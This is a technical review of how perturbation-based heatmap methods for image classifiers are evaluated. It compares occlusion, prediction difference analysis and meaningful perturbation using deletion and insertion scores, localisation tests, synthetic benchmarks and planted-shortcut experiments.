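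The network's training also mattered. The two ResNet-50s have the same design, but one was trained on heavily altered images. It could still recognise photographs with large areas of flat colour, but the standard version often could not.

The R-OMS score measures how little a deletion disturbs the prediction, not whether it removed the right information, so a high score does not prove that a fill is good. A fill that left the image unchanged would score well because the probability would stay at its starting value, and so would an inpainter that restores deleted snow.

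R-OMS also determines how much a heatmap can improve on a random order. If a random order scores 0.2, a heatmap can lower the deletion score by at most 0.2 but raise the insertion score by up to 0.8. In the experiments, when R-OMS was higher, the methods differed more in their deletion scores (correlation 0.88) and less in their insertion scores (correlation −0.92). When R-OMS was low, the random order beat established heatmap methods on both scores.

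They therefore subtract the deletion score from the insertion score and call the result the symmetric relevance gain:

$$\text{SRG} = \text{insertion} - \text{deletion}$$

On this measure, a random order scores 0 on average, and the theoretical maximum is 1 with any fill. The measure reduced the number of distinct rankings across the 40 strategies to seven, and the remaining disagreements involved neighbouring or low-ranked methods. For LRP, its variance across strategies was 0.0005, compared with 0.0110 for LRP's gain over the random order with deletion alone and 0.0128 with insertion alone.

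However, the measure does not settle which ranking is better in the linear example. When deleted features are filled with zeros, ranking feature 2 first gives a gain of 0.33 and ranking feature 1 first gives −0.33. When they are filled with the means, the two gains swap. Subtracting the scores corrects for how quickly a fill ruins the image, but each fill still compares the input with a different reference.

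Picard and colleagues repeated the test with ten fills and twelve heatmap methods and found the new measure as unstable as the deletion and insertion scores. They attribute the difference to the earlier fills, which they think removed little information. Comparing twelve methods instead of six may also have contributed, because it allows far more possible rankings and gives close scores more chances to swap places.

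### When random pixels beat a heatmap

The result of a deletion test can also depend on how the deleted pixels are arranged. Wang and Wang (2022) found in *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* that deleting random pixels from ImageNet photographs at first lowered a VGG-16 network's score faster than deleting the pixels that Grad-CAM ranked highest. The random order is unlikely to be more faithful. Random pixels are scattered over the whole image, so deleting them disturbs fine detail everywhere, whereas Grad-CAM's pixels form one compact area.

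To separate the two effects, Wang and Wang deleted random pixels from within the area that Grad-CAM ranked highest. The score fell faster than when they deleted pixels in Grad-CAM's order or at random from the whole image. Grad-CAM had therefore found a relevant area, but the ordinary test didn't show this because the area was compact. The gradient-based methods that did best in their comparison also marked isolated pixels.

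Deleting pixels one at a time puts smooth maps at a disadvantage, whether or not they are faithful. This would affect the soft masks of meaningful perturbation and enlarged occlusion maps. Deleting squares or segments reduces the problem, but the test then cannot check details smaller than a single square or segment.

### Retraining the network

An older remedy for unfamiliar images is to train the network on them. Sara Hooker and colleagues proposed a test called ROAR (remove and retrain), which deletes the highest-scored pixels from every image in the dataset, trains a new network on the result, and measures how far accuracy falls. Poolpol and colleagues recount that several heatmap methods did little better than a random ranking. Wang and Wang note that the test takes a lot of computation because every change in the number of deleted pixels requires a new network.

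A bigger problem is that the new network may use different evidence from the original. Suppose a network recognises cars only by the left wheel, and a heatmap correctly marks that wheel. After researchers delete the left wheel from all the training images, the new network can learn to use the right wheel instead. Its accuracy then stays high, so the correct heatmap gets a bad score. The new network can also learn to recognise an object from the shape of the hole, so deleting exactly the object's pixels may not remove the evidence.

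ROAD (remove and debias), a later test, avoids retraining by keeping the original network and using fills meant to stay close to the training data. But the result again depends on how good the fill is.

### Silicon wafers and breast scans

Two studies from 2026 show the effects of changing the fill in images other than everyday photographs. Jia, Zhao and Li (2026), in *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection*, tested heatmaps for networks that classify defects on silicon wafers from grid images showing which chips failed. They paired each of four networks with a heatmap method suited to it and calculated deletion scores on 198 images with two fills.

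| Network and heatmap method | Zeros | Blur |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-Tiny, attention rollout | 0.221 | 0.693 |
| Swin-Tiny, Grad-CAM | 0.440 | 0.700 |
| ResNet-18, Grad-CAM | 0.486 | 0.559 |
| DenseNet-121, Grad-CAM | 0.544 | 0.681 |

Attention rollout, which combines a transformer's attention weights across its layers, scored clearly best when deleted pixels were set to zero but next to last when they were blurred. Zero stands for the background outside the wafer, so it removes a failed chip completely, while a blurred cluster of failed chips may still be recognisable. Jia and colleagues suggest that blurring penalises attention rollout because its maps mark small, precise spots, whose blurred surroundings still reveal the defect. The scores also reflect differences between the networks, so they can't be used to rank the heatmap methods.

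When the test replaced deleted pixels with zeros, RISE scored between 0.091 and 0.130 on all four networks, far better than any of the paired methods. RISE also hides parts of the image with zeros, and Jia and colleagues did not repeat this comparison with blur, so some of its advantage may come from the shared fill. Even with the shared fill, RISE scored worse than Grad-CAM on three of the four networks when tested on photographs of industrial products.

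In the breast MRI study, Poolpol and colleagues compared four ways of removing patches from a scan. Three replace the patches with black, white or the scan's own darkest value. The black and white values lie far outside the scans' brightness range. The fourth blocks the transformer's attention to the patches, so they have no effect on the prediction. The table shows deletion scores for a random order and three of the heatmap methods.

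| Ranking | Black | Darkest value | White | Blocked attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0.355 | 0.476 | 0.409 | 0.512 |
| Gradient attention rollout | 0.346 | 0.327 | 0.342 | 0.336 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.323 | 0.332 | 0.336 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.388 | 0.383 | 0.417 |

Poolpol and colleagues conclude that the rankings depend strongly on how the test removes patches. These deletion scores support a weaker claim, because the same two methods lead in every column and the differences between them are well within the margins of error. The removal method mainly affected how well the test separated heatmaps from a random order. With black fill, the test hardly distinguished any method from chance, and Grad-CAM's lead over the random order was 0.008, compared with 0.176 with blocked attention.

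### No direct comparison of the three methods

No published study seems to have run occlusion, prediction difference analysis and meaningful perturbation on the same network and scored all three. The computation required may be one reason. With its original settings, prediction difference analysis would need about 46 million classifier runs just to make heatmaps for 100 photographs.

Agarwal and Nguyen's experiments provide the closest evidence, although they included only occlusion and meaningful perturbation of the three methods. Meaningful perturbation had the better deletion score on both photograph collections. The test filled deleted areas with grey, as occlusion does, so a matching fill cannot explain this result. However, the result may be at least partly due to meaningful perturbation's search for small, effective deletions.

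The closest result for prediction difference analysis is PredDiff's score of 0.33 in the benchmark by Blücher and colleagues. This score cannot be compared with Agarwal and Nguyen's scores because the two studies used different measures, fills and image pieces.

A fair comparison would make heatmaps with each of the three sampling schemes, using grey, blur and conditional sampling as fills wherever the method allows it. It would then calculate deletion and insertion scores with several fills, including at least one that none of the maps had used. If meaningful perturbation's search scored best with every fill, a match between the map's fill and the test's could not be the reason. If the best-scoring method changed with the test's fill, the scores would not support a general ranking of the three.

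## Which method concentrates on the object, and does that make it better?

A researcher can also evaluate a heatmap without deleting pixels, by comparing it with a box or outline that a person has drawn around the object. This comparison can test the survey's claim that meaningful perturbation gives maps more concentrated around the region of interest. Fong and Vedaldi compared their method with occlusion this way, and which method scored better depended on the measure.

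### Four measures

Bounding-box localisation turns the heatmap into a box. Researchers keep the pixels that score above a threshold, draw the smallest box $B$ around them and compare it with the labelled box $G$. The usual measure is intersection over union (IoU), the area that the two boxes share divided by the area that they cover together:

$$\text{IoU} = \frac{|B\cap G|}{|B\cup G|}$$

An IoU below 0.5 usually counts as an error. Qiu (2026), in *Rethinking weakly supervised localization on chest radiographs*, points out that a box 5.92 times as large as the labelled one cannot score above 0.17, wherever it is placed. A box can also be too small to pass. If a network recognises a dog by its face, and the face fills a quarter of the dog's box, a perfect map of the face scores only 0.25.

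The pointing game uses only the highest-scored pixel of each heatmap. A map counts as a hit if that pixel lies on the object, and a method's score is the share of its maps that are hits.

Relevance mass is the share of the map's total weight that falls inside the labelled region. The review *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) calls this calculation the energy-based pointing game when the region is a labelled box. This measure is the closest to concentration as defined earlier, but it also depends on the object's size, so a uniform map scores 0.4 if the object fills 40 per cent of the image.

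Fong and Vedaldi added a measure that needs no labelled object. They draw a box around the highlighted area, blur everything inside it and run the classifier. For each heatmap, they look for the smallest box that produces 80, 90, 95 or 99 per cent of the drop in probability caused by blurring the whole image.

IoU and the pointing game can disagree about which of two maps is better. Suppose an object is 100 pixels square. One map highlights the object and a 5-pixel border around it, but peaks in the border. Its bounding box has an IoU of 0.83, but the map counts as a miss in the pointing game. A second map peaks in the middle of the object and has a halo that extends 26 pixels beyond it on every side, as an occlusion map made with a 53-pixel square might. This map counts as a hit, but its IoU is only 0.43 if the threshold keeps the halo.

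### Meaningful perturbation against occlusion

Fong and Vedaldi ran the localisation test with GoogLeNet on about 50,000 ImageNet photographs. They tried three rules for thresholding a heatmap: keep the pixels above a fraction of its maximum, keep the highest-scored pixels that together carry a given share of its weight, or keep the pixels above a multiple of its mean. They tuned the setting for each method and rule on separate images. The table shows the error rates of their method, occlusion and two methods that work backwards through the network.

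| Threshold rule | Meaningful perturbation | Occlusion | Gradient | Excitation backprop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraction of the maximum | 44.0% | 51.2% | 46.0% | 46.1% |
| Share of the weight | 43.1% | 49.4% | 43.9% | 38.7% |
| Multiple of the mean | 43.2% | 48.6% | 41.7% | 39.0% |

Meaningful perturbation beat occlusion under every thresholding rule, by 5.4 to 7.2 percentage points. Agarwal and Nguyen later found the same order with a ResNet-50. Meaningful perturbation's rank against the other two methods depended on the rule. It came first when the threshold was a fraction of the maximum, but third when it was a multiple of the mean.

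The tuned settings also suggest that occlusion maps are more diffuse. The best boxes for meaningful perturbation enclosed the pixels carrying 95 per cent of the map's weight, compared with 55 per cent for occlusion, probably because much of occlusion's remaining weight lay outside the object. Part of this spread comes from the grey fill, and Agarwal and Nguyen found that using an inpainter instead made occlusion maps slightly better at locating objects.

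The localisation result has two weaknesses. Fong and Vedaldi set the size penalty to ten times its default and searched for masks that lowered the scores of the network's top five classes together, so the result may not hold for an ordinary map that explains one class. The errors are also high. In Agarwal and Nguyen's sample, a box around the whole photograph had an error of about 39 per cent. If the larger set is similar, using that box for every photograph would give a lower error than either method.

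Meaningful perturbation also gave the smallest suppressing boxes on average, at all four levels. This is good evidence that its maps highlight small regions with a large effect. However, both the test and the method's objective reward a small blurred area that lowers the class probability, which gives the method an advantage over occlusion maps made with grey squares.

For the pointing game, Fong and Vedaldi used about 20,000 photographs from COCO, a collection of everyday scenes that often contain several objects. They called an image difficult if the target class covered less than a quarter of it and at least one other class was present. They also tested two variants of occlusion that used blurred circles instead of squares. One used circles of a fixed size. The other used several sizes, selected the 10% of circles that lowered the score most, and pointed to the centre of the smallest of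 these.

| Method | Hits, all images | Hits, difficult images |
|---|---|---|
| Centre of the image | 27.93% | 17.86% |
| Meaningful perturbation | 37.49% | 30.64% |
| Occlusion | 44.50% | 36.45% |
| Occlusion, fixed blurred circles | 45.41% | 37.45% |
| Occlusion, smallest effective circle | 42.31% | 33.87% |

Occlusion did slightly better with blurred circles, so blur does not explain why meaningful perturbation lost. Fong and Vedaldi conclude that blurring and choosing the smallest effective region are both sound ideas, although their implementation works poorly on this task. The table supports the first idea better than the second, because choosing the smallest effective circle gave fewer hits than using circles of a fixed size.

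The method's weakness on very small objects probably contributed. The roughness penalty pushes the mask towards soft edges, which can lie mostly inside a large object but have to spill over the outline of an object only a few mask cells wide. This should matter less on ImageNet than on COCO, because ImageNet photographs usually show one large object.

Small objects may not explain the whole gap, however. Meaningful perturbation got 84 per cent as many hits as occlusion on both sets, but if small objects were the only cause, it should have fallen further behind on the difficult images, where the target is smaller. The comparison is rough, because an object that fills a fifth of the image counts as difficult but is not very small.

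Another likely reason is that a mask's peak may not be meaningful. Occlusion measures a separate drop for each position, so its maximum marks the square with the largest effect. The mask search doesn't have to rank the pixels within a region that it deletes completely. Extremal perturbations have the same problem, because their nearly black-and-white masks have no single highest point, so Fong and colleagues use the blurred sum of several masks for the pointing game.

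With this change, extremal perturbations scored 51.5 per cent on COCO with a VGG16 network, compared with 54.2 for Grad-CAM and 50.8 for RISE. A mask search can therefore do well at pointing, although the better peak may not be the only cause, because the new method also uses the preservation game and a fixed area. On PASCAL VOC, an older collection with larger objects, always pointing to the centre of the image scored 69.6 per cent, so a high score there is weak evidence that a map has found anything.

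The survey is therefore partly right that meaningful perturbation produces more concentrated heatmaps than occlusion. Its boxes are tighter, but its highest point is less likely to lie on the object. Nobody seems to have compared the relevance mass of the two methods on the same photographs, which would be the most direct test.

### Prediction difference analysis

There is less evidence for prediction difference analysis. Zintgraf and colleagues report that conditional sampling gave more specific maps than marginal sampling throughout their experiments, but they show only the ostrich and the saxophone and do not measure how well the maps overlap with the objects. None of the later studies compares the two kinds of sampling using labelled objects.

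Seo, Oh and Oh (2018), in *Regional Multi-scale Approach for Visually Pleasing Explanations of Deep Neural Networks*, measured how well the finished maps matched objects. They chose 100 ImageNet photographs of a single object on a white background and compared six methods at many thresholds, using precision (the share of highlighted pixels that lie on the object), recall (the share of the object that the map highlights) and the F-measure, which combines the two. Their own method had the highest F-measure and Grad-CAM came second, so prediction difference analysis, whose scores they describe as scattered within the object and leaking into the background, was third at best.

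An alternative method deletes whole image segments at five scales, from 2 to 32 segments, and averages the results. It needs only 62 deletions, and its maps follow the outlines of objects closely. But the outlines come from the segmentation software, which doesn't use the classifier. If the network used only a dog's nose, and at one scale the nose shared a segment with the rest of the dog, the map for that scale would mark the whole dog. This would raise recall but make the map less faithful to what the network used.

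Yi, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Visual Explanation for Black-Box Classifiers*, attribute the leakage to the normal distribution. In their example, VGG19 gives a photograph of a bird a 0.44 probability of being a ptarmigan. Replacing part of the background with samples from the normal distribution lowers this to 0.16, while replacing part of the bird lowers it only to 0.19. When the samples come instead from a neural network they trained to generate patches, replacing the background has little effect and the map centres on the bird.

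On 5,000 ImageNet photographs, the new fills also gave better average deletion scores than fills drawn from the normal distribution. This supports using better conditional sampling, but the scores do not measure how much of the maps' weight fell on the objects. The ptarmigan map may be tighter only because the new fills restored background evidence, as an inpainter does when it puts back the snow that the wolf classifier uses.

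Gu and Tresp show a photograph of a tiger in which prediction difference analysis marks the grass as well as the tiger. They attribute this to saturation. If deleting any one patch of the tiger barely changes the output, even a small drop from deleting grass can look important.

### A compact map of spread-out evidence

A concentrated map is faithful only if the evidence is concentrated too. Suppose a network recognises "seashore" by the sand, which fills most of the photograph, and every patch of sand counts equally. Suppose also that blurring sand over a fifth of the image is enough to change the prediction, whichever sand is blurred. A faithful map would mark all the sand, but meaningful perturbation can stop after marking a fifth of the image.

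The penalties then favour one compact patch. On the method's grid of 784 cells, a fully deleted rectangle of 12 by 13 cells covers a fifth of the image and adds 0.50 to the default roughness penalty, while 156 isolated cells would add 6.24. The mask would therefore show only one patch of sand, and the patch's position could depend on where the search started. The mask would spread out only if the network kept recognising the seashore until most of the sand was deleted.

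Yi and colleagues argue that such penalties make maps easier to read but less faithful. They do not measure this loss, and without the penalties the masks can contain artefacts, which are unfaithful too. But the seashore example shows why a compact mask is weak evidence that the network relies on one compact thing. A minimal mask can also leave out evidence that the network needs, as in the horse-and-cart example.

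Conversely, a faithful map can score badly on localisation. *SVD-Fusion CAM* (2026) notes that if a classifier uses the surroundings, localisation measures penalise a map for showing this. In one of Fong and Vedaldi's photographs, labelled "chocolate sauce", the mask highlights a spoon rather than the jar of sauce. They blurred each object separately and found that the spoon mattered more to the network, possibly because the class contains more pictures of spoons than of jars. If the labelled box surrounded the jar, this map would fail the pointing game even though it correctly shows what the network relied on.

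*Ablation Path Saliency* (2022) suggests that misses like this one may be the most informative results of the pointing game. It also gives a reason to keep using the test. Several methods already score highly, which suggests that classifiers mostly do use the labelled objects, so a new method that scores far lower is suspect. This argument works for an average over many ordinary photographs, but it helps little with a single map or with a classifier that may have learned a shortcut.

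In *On the Coherency of Quantitative Evaluation of Visual Explanations*, Vandersmissen and Oramas (2024) made maps of ImageNet photographs with eight methods, including occlusion. For each method, they checked whether the photographs with a hit in the pointing game also had better insertion, deletion or ROAD scores. With a ResNet-50, the correlations all lay between −0.22 and 0.09. Because they compare different photographs, differences in object size or in the network's confidence could hide a link between the pointing game and the other scores.

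Another of their results avoids this problem. They blurred the maps from SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of an image, and tested them again on the same photographs. The average insertion score rose from 0.387 to 0.565, but the share of hits fell only from 89.45 to 88.96 per cent. The pointing game depends only on where the map peaks, so even a large change in the rest of the map does not affect the result.

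### Good overlap without the classifier

A map can match the labelled region without using the classifier. In *Explaining AI-Image Detection*, Kuturin, Sotnikov and colleagues (2026) tested heatmaps for a network that detects AI-generated photographs. They used 368 photographs with local AI edits and compared each heatmap with the region that the editing tool had been asked to change. A plain blob in the centre of the image scored about as well as their best heatmap on average precision, which measures how well a map ranks edited pixels above the others. But deleting the area highlighted by the blob changed the detector's score no more than deleting the area highlighted by a random map.

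Qiu found a similar problem in chest X-rays. The study moved each box drawn from a heatmap to a position that did not depend on the map, such as the centre of the image, and kept its size the same. For enlarged hearts, boxes at a fixed position always passed a lenient overlap test, because the heart is in roughly the same place in every image. On one of the two datasets, Grad-CAM and a related method beat the moved boxes for only two to four of seven findings.

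Qiu then multiplied the classifier's map by a second map, in which a separate network marks patches that look unusual compared with other people's X-rays. The combined map matched the radiologists' boxes better on a strict overlap test, but it was the least faithful of the three maps Qiu checked against the effects of occluding parts of the image. This makes sense, because the added map describes the patient's X-ray rather than the classifier. The combined map might help someone find a lesion, but it is a worse guide to why the classifier made its prediction.

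Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues (2026), in *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains*, tested whether localization and faithfulness improve together when the classifier is trained differently. They used 3,064 brain scans from 233 patients with one of three types of tumour. They trained one ResNet-50 normally and another with an added rule that its Grad-CAM map should move with the image when it is flipped or cropped. Neither network saw the tumour outlines during training. IROF in the table is a deletion test that removes whole image segments, and higher scores are better.

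| Measure | Ordinary training | Training with the added rule |
|---|---|---|
| Pointing game | 27.24% | 36.02% |
| Relevance mass | 11.17% | 18.01% |
| Insertion score | 0.73 | 0.78 |
| Deletion score (lower is better) | 0.36 | 0.41 |
| IROF | 0.57 | 0.57 |

The second network's maps overlapped more with the tumours, but only their insertion score improved; the deletion score worsened and IROF stayed the same. Insertion minus deletion, the symmetric relevance gain, is 0.37 for both networks. The scores may differ this way because the second network keeps a higher class probability when parts of a scan are missing, which would raise both the insertion and deletion scores without making the maps more faithful.

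In this study, relevance mass rose by more than half with no consistent gain in faithfulness. This does not show that better overlap makes a map less faithful, because the differences in the insertion and deletion scores are small compared with the variation between groups of patients, and the experiment used one dataset, one random seed and Grad-CAM rather than a perturbation method.

Both networks classified pituitary tumours correctly more than 94 per cent of the time, yet less than 6 per cent of the maps' weight fell on the tumour. The maps may still be right, because earlier work found that the type of tumour in this dataset can be predicted from other parts of the scan, partly because of how the slices were selected. If the networks used those parts, a map centred on the tumour would be wrong. Hiding the tumours and checking whether the networks still name the right type would help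 show whether they did.

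## Where do spurious areas in a heatmap come from?

A highlighted area away from the labelled object can mean that the heatmap is wrong or that the classifier uses something unexpected. We can't tell which from the heatmap alone, but we can often find out by editing the image.

The spoon in Fong and Vedaldi's "chocolate sauce" photograph is not a spurious area, because blurring it lowered the probability of "chocolate sauce" more than blurring the jar did. The network may have learned to use spoons as a shortcut from training pictures with more spoons than jars. One could test this by checking whether it still predicts "chocolate sauce" for pictures of spoons without any sauce.

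Blurring a region can also expose a spurious area. The contrastive excitation backprop method marked the back bumper in a photograph of a truck. When Fong and Vedaldi blurred a box there, the probability of the truck class rose from 0.717 to 0.850, so the bumper was not supporting the prediction. They used blur both for these edits and for computing their masks, so repeating the edits with another fill would strengthen both results.

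A region may matter even if editing it leaves the output unchanged, because other evidence can make up for it. For example, removing one of a car's two wheels may have no effect while the other is still there. Testing for this requires repeating the edit with the other evidence already removed.

Some highlighted areas look meaningless to a person but are still correct. An adversarial example is an image with faint noise added to make a classifier answer wrongly. Fong and Vedaldi's masks for such images looked abnormal, and a second network could tell from the mask whether an image was adversarial 93.6 per cent of the time. Blurring the images with these masks restored the original label in 41 per cent of 5,000 cases. But blurring any part of an image may weaken such noise, and Fong and Vedaldi report no comparison with random masks of the same size.

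### Features that only cancel noise

A classifier can also use a feature that carries no information about the class by itself. In *XAI-TRIS*, Clark, Wilming and Haufe (2023) give the example of a background that reveals the lighting, which helps a network correct the object's brightness. Statisticians call such features suppressor variables.

Suppose the class is $s = 1$ or $s = -1$, and $n$ is random noise. Feature 1 is $s + n$ and feature 2 is $n$. A classifier that subtracts feature 2 from feature 1 gets $s$ exactly, although feature 2 contains no information about the class. If $s = 1$ and $n = 3$, the features are 4 and 3, and the output is 1.

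Replacing feature 2 with zero raises the output to 4, so feature 2 scores −3. Conditional sampling also gives feature 2 a nonzero score. When feature 1 is 4, feature 2 must be 3 or 5. If these values are equally likely, the average output is 0 and feature 2 scores 1.

Clark and colleagues count such a mark as an error because they call a feature important only if it is statistically linked to the class. The mark is correct under the definition of faithfulness used so far, since the output depends on feature 2. Clark and colleagues' definition suits a doctor who wants to learn where a disease shows in a scan, but someone looking for faults in the classifier needs to see the suppressor.

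### Errors that each method adds

| Method | Source of spurious areas | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | The network reacts to the grey square | Use another fill |
| Occlusion | The square reaches the evidence from outside | Use a smaller square |
| Prediction difference analysis | Too few random fills | Draw new fills, or more of them |
| Prediction difference analysis | The fills don't suit their surroundings | Look at the fills and try a better generative model |
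| Meaningful perturbation | The mask creates a pattern that disrupts the network | Simplify the mask's shape and apply it with other fills |
| Meaningful perturbation | Smoothing spreads the mask beyond the evidence | Use a finer mask or a weaker roughness penalty |
| Meaningful perturbation | The result depends on where the search starts and stops | Change the starting mask and the number of steps |

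For occlusion, changing the size of the square is a simple way to recognise a halo, because the halo grows with the square. Enlarging the square from 29 to 41 pixels should widen the mark by about 12 pixels. Testing a separate mark far from the object requires changing the square's fill instead, because the square may be affecting the network even at that distance.

Repeating prediction difference analysis with new random fills makes it possible to tell chance errors from systematic ones. Suppose the class probability typically varies by 0.1 from one fill to the next. The average over ten fills then varies by about 0.03, so a patch that has no effect can easily score 0.03 in either direction. Spurious areas that arise this way move or vanish when the analysis is repeated.

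A poor model of the surroundings produces a mark that more sampling doesn't remove. If every fill for a patch of grass looks unlike grass, the probability may fall every time, and averaging over more fills only measures the wrong effect more precisely. Using an inpainter can test for this, but a mark that disappears may have reflected real background evidence that the inpainter restored, like the snow behind the husky.

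For meaningful perturbation, the checks must cover the search as well as the fill, because too little or too much smoothing can produce spurious areas.

### How much the settings change a map

Bansal and colleagues changed one setting at a time and compared the resulting maps for the same photograph. They used GoogLeNet, ResNet-50 and "robust" versions of both, trained to withstand small pixel changes designed to cause errors. The table shows the average structural similarity of the maps.

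| What they changed | GoogLeNet | ResNet-50 | Robust GoogLeNet | Robust ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion: patch size, 5 to 53 pixels | 0.62 | 0.82 | 0.65 | 0.69 |
| LIME: random seed | 0.59 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.67 |
| Meaningful perturbation: random starting mask | 0.74 | 0.72 | 0.96 | 0.95 |

Bansal and colleagues used random starting masks because the standard circular mask favours the middle of the image, where ImageNet objects usually are. Keeping the circular mask makes the map easier to reproduce but hides how much the map depends on the starting mask.

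The number of search steps also affects how noisy the mask is. In one search on a photograph of a studio couch, with the ordinary ResNet-50, the mask looked stable after 209, 379 and 409 steps but noisy after 289, 309, 319 and 449. Stopping at the standard 300 steps would have ended the search between two noisy masks. With the robust ResNet-50, the mask settled after about ten steps.

A wider blur made the maps more scattered for the ordinary ResNet-50 but more compact for the robust version, so users can't assume that widening the blur will clean up a map.

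Bansal and colleagues also compared how much each setting changed the average insertion score. The number of steps changed it 74 times as much as the starting mask did, and the blur width 16.6 times as much. The figure of 74 probably exaggerates the risk in normal use, because their experiments used as few as 10 steps, when a search on an ordinary network has barely begun. The starting mask could still affect individual maps more than these averages suggest, since errors in individual maps can cancel out in an average.

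The robust networks give steadier maps, but they are different classifiers. Their ImageNet accuracies are 51 and 56 per cent, compared with 69 and 76 per cent for the ordinary versions.

Stability is also different from faithfulness. Occlusion with fixed settings produces the same map every time, so any spurious halo reappears in each run. A highlighted area that moves when the starting mask changes can still show real evidence if each of several regions is enough for the prediction, as in Byra and Skibbe's boat photograph.

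### Images in which part cannot matter

We can be certain that a mark is spurious only if it lies on a part of the image that cannot affect the output. Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2022) created such parts in *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods*. Their DiFull setting puts four photographs in a 2 × 2 grid, but the network processes each one separately and gives each its own output. The score for the top-left photograph therefore depends only on that photograph, and any weight its heatmap puts in the other three cells is an error. The bottom-right photograph shows the same class as the top-left one, to detect methods that mark anything resembling the class.

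A map's score is the share of its positive weight that lies in the correct cell, so a uniform map scores 0.25. Rao and colleagues made 2,000 maps per method for each of two networks, VGG11 and ResNet-18. They ran two perturbation methods, occlusion with a 16-pixel square and RISE with 1,000 masks. In their plots, occlusion scored high and RISE scored low. The RISE maps were well placed for about half the images and noisy for the rest.

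RISE had only a quarter or less of its usual number of masks, which adds noise. Its raw scores also give a region that doesn't affect the output the average output instead of zero. If the correct cell scores 0.7 and the other three score 0.6 each, only 28 per cent of the weight lies in the correct cell. Subtracting the part of the score that all four cells share would make the test fairer to RISE.

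Occlusion succeeds on DiFull simply because a grey square in another cell cannot change the output. DiFull therefore removes the reaction to grey that creates spurious areas in ordinary photographs. Prediction difference analysis would measure no change in those cells either, and a mask search would only increase its size penalty by deleting them. All three methods should do well, except where patches or soft masks cross a border between cells, so DiFull would be a poor way to rank them.

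Rao and colleagues also used an ordinary grid, in which the network sees all four photographs together. In one example, two breeds of dog were in opposite corners, and the occlusion map for one breed marked both dogs. The map was faithful, because the breeds share simple features such as textures and the second dog did affect the score. A test that penalised every mark outside the correct cell would have wrongly counted the mark on the second dog as an error.

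### Artificial scenes and shapes

*Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (Arras, Osman and Samek, 2020) tests heatmaps on images of computer-generated objects on a plain grey surface. A network answers questions such as what material the tiny cyan sphere is made of, and a good heatmap should mark that sphere. On simple questions, layer-wise relevance propagation put 85 per cent of its weight on the correct object, and integrated gradients put 71 per cent there. The paper compares ten methods, but none of them is occlusion, prediction difference analysis or a mask search.

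Integrated gradients needs a reference image much as a deletion needs a fill, so its result is still useful here. Arras and colleagues got 71 per cent with the average colour of the training images as the reference, but only 27 per cent with black. The method multiplies each pixel's averaged gradient by the pixel's difference from the reference. The whole grey surface differs from black and can therefore receive weight, but it hardly differs from the average colour, which is also grey.

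The better reference therefore keeps the heatmap's background free of highlighted areas, whether or not the network uses the background. A grey occlusion square would have the same advantage on these scenes, so a good score on them would not show that grey works well on other pictures.

The network may also use more than the correct object, since it might judge whether a sphere is "tiny" by comparing it with its neighbours. To check, Arras and colleagues repeated the test with questions about colour, whose answers depend only on the object itself. The scores of the three best methods rose by at most 0.02, so this problem seems small.

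In *XAI-TRIS*, Clark and colleagues hid a T-shaped or L-shaped block in noise and compared sixteen methods. LIME, one of the four methods in their main results, often produced maps that made no sense for any of the three kinds of classifier. The study mostly used each method's default settings, so other settings might have improved LIME's maps.

Smoothing the noise correlated background pixels with those in the shape, so the background pixels could act as suppressors. Most methods then put more weight outside the shape. When the shape could also move and rotate, a simple edge detector that never runs the classifier beat nearly all of them. Some of that extra weight may be faithful, because the classifiers may use the suppressors.

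### Planted shortcuts

Researchers can also teach a network a shortcut and see whether heatmaps reveal it. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) placed all birds in front of sky and all dogs in front of bamboo forest. The trained network told empty skies from empty forests 97 per cent of the time, so it had learned the backgrounds.

The test compared each map with an ideal one that puts all its weight on the background. Integrated gradients had the highest structural similarity to this ideal, 0.70, while the two perturbation methods tested, LIME and KernelSHAP, scored 0.59 and 0.58. But the network may also have used the animals, and if so, the "ideal" map is wrong. Placing dogs in front of sky would show whether the animal or the background determines the network's answer.

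Adebayo and colleagues also weighted the ideal map by each method's map of the same background without an animal. LIME's score rose to 0.88 and KernelSHAP's to 0.78. High scores on this second comparison mostly reflect consistency, since VarGrad, a gradient method, scored 0.98 on it but only 0.075 against the unweighted ideal map.

The textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) describes a network that learned to associate a white square in the corner with "automobile". On images with the square, a gradient map peaked there 96 per cent of the time and Grad-CAM 100 per cent. On images without it, Grad-CAM still peaked in that corner 92 per cent of the time, compared with 56 per cent for the gradient map. The textbook therefore treats Grad-CAM as the more trustworthy detector.

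That conclusion needs another test, because the empty corner could be evidence against "automobile", or Grad-CAM could be marking it by mistake. An occlusion map would depend on the fill color. A white patch of the right size could reintroduce the shortcut and change the output, while a black patch might leave that corner of the map blank.

No one seems to have compared occlusion, prediction difference analysis and meaningful perturbation on a test with a known answer, so the survey's claim that meaningful perturbation produces far fewer spurious areas remains untested.

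### Finding shortcuts across many images

Detecting an unknown shortcut is harder, because nobody knows in advance which marks to check. *RoentMod* (2025), a study of chest X-rays, points out that experts have to review large sets of heatmaps by hand. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) describes a study in which radiologists used heatmaps to judge whether a network relied on arrows, side markers or image borders. The researchers then generated versions of the images with a different COVID-19 status, which showed both relevant and spurious features.

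People can't recognise every shortcut by eye. For example, a network may detect a patient's sex from a brain scan when a doctor can't. Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues (2025) address this problem in *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations*. Besides the network suspected of using the shortcut, they train one for the same diagnosis on data balanced by sex, and another to predict sex.

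They make heatmaps for all three networks, divide each image into regions and rank the regions by average score. They then take each region's median rank over the test images to get one ranking per network. The suspect network is probably using sex as a shortcut if its ranking is more similar to the sex predictor's than the balanced network's ranking is.

The comparison works with any heatmap method, but that method's errors carry over. If a method marks high-contrast regions regardless of what the network does, all three rankings will agree. A partial correlation, which corrects for what two rankings share with the third, only reduces this problem. If each pair correlates at 0.5 for this reason alone, the partial correlation is still 0.33.

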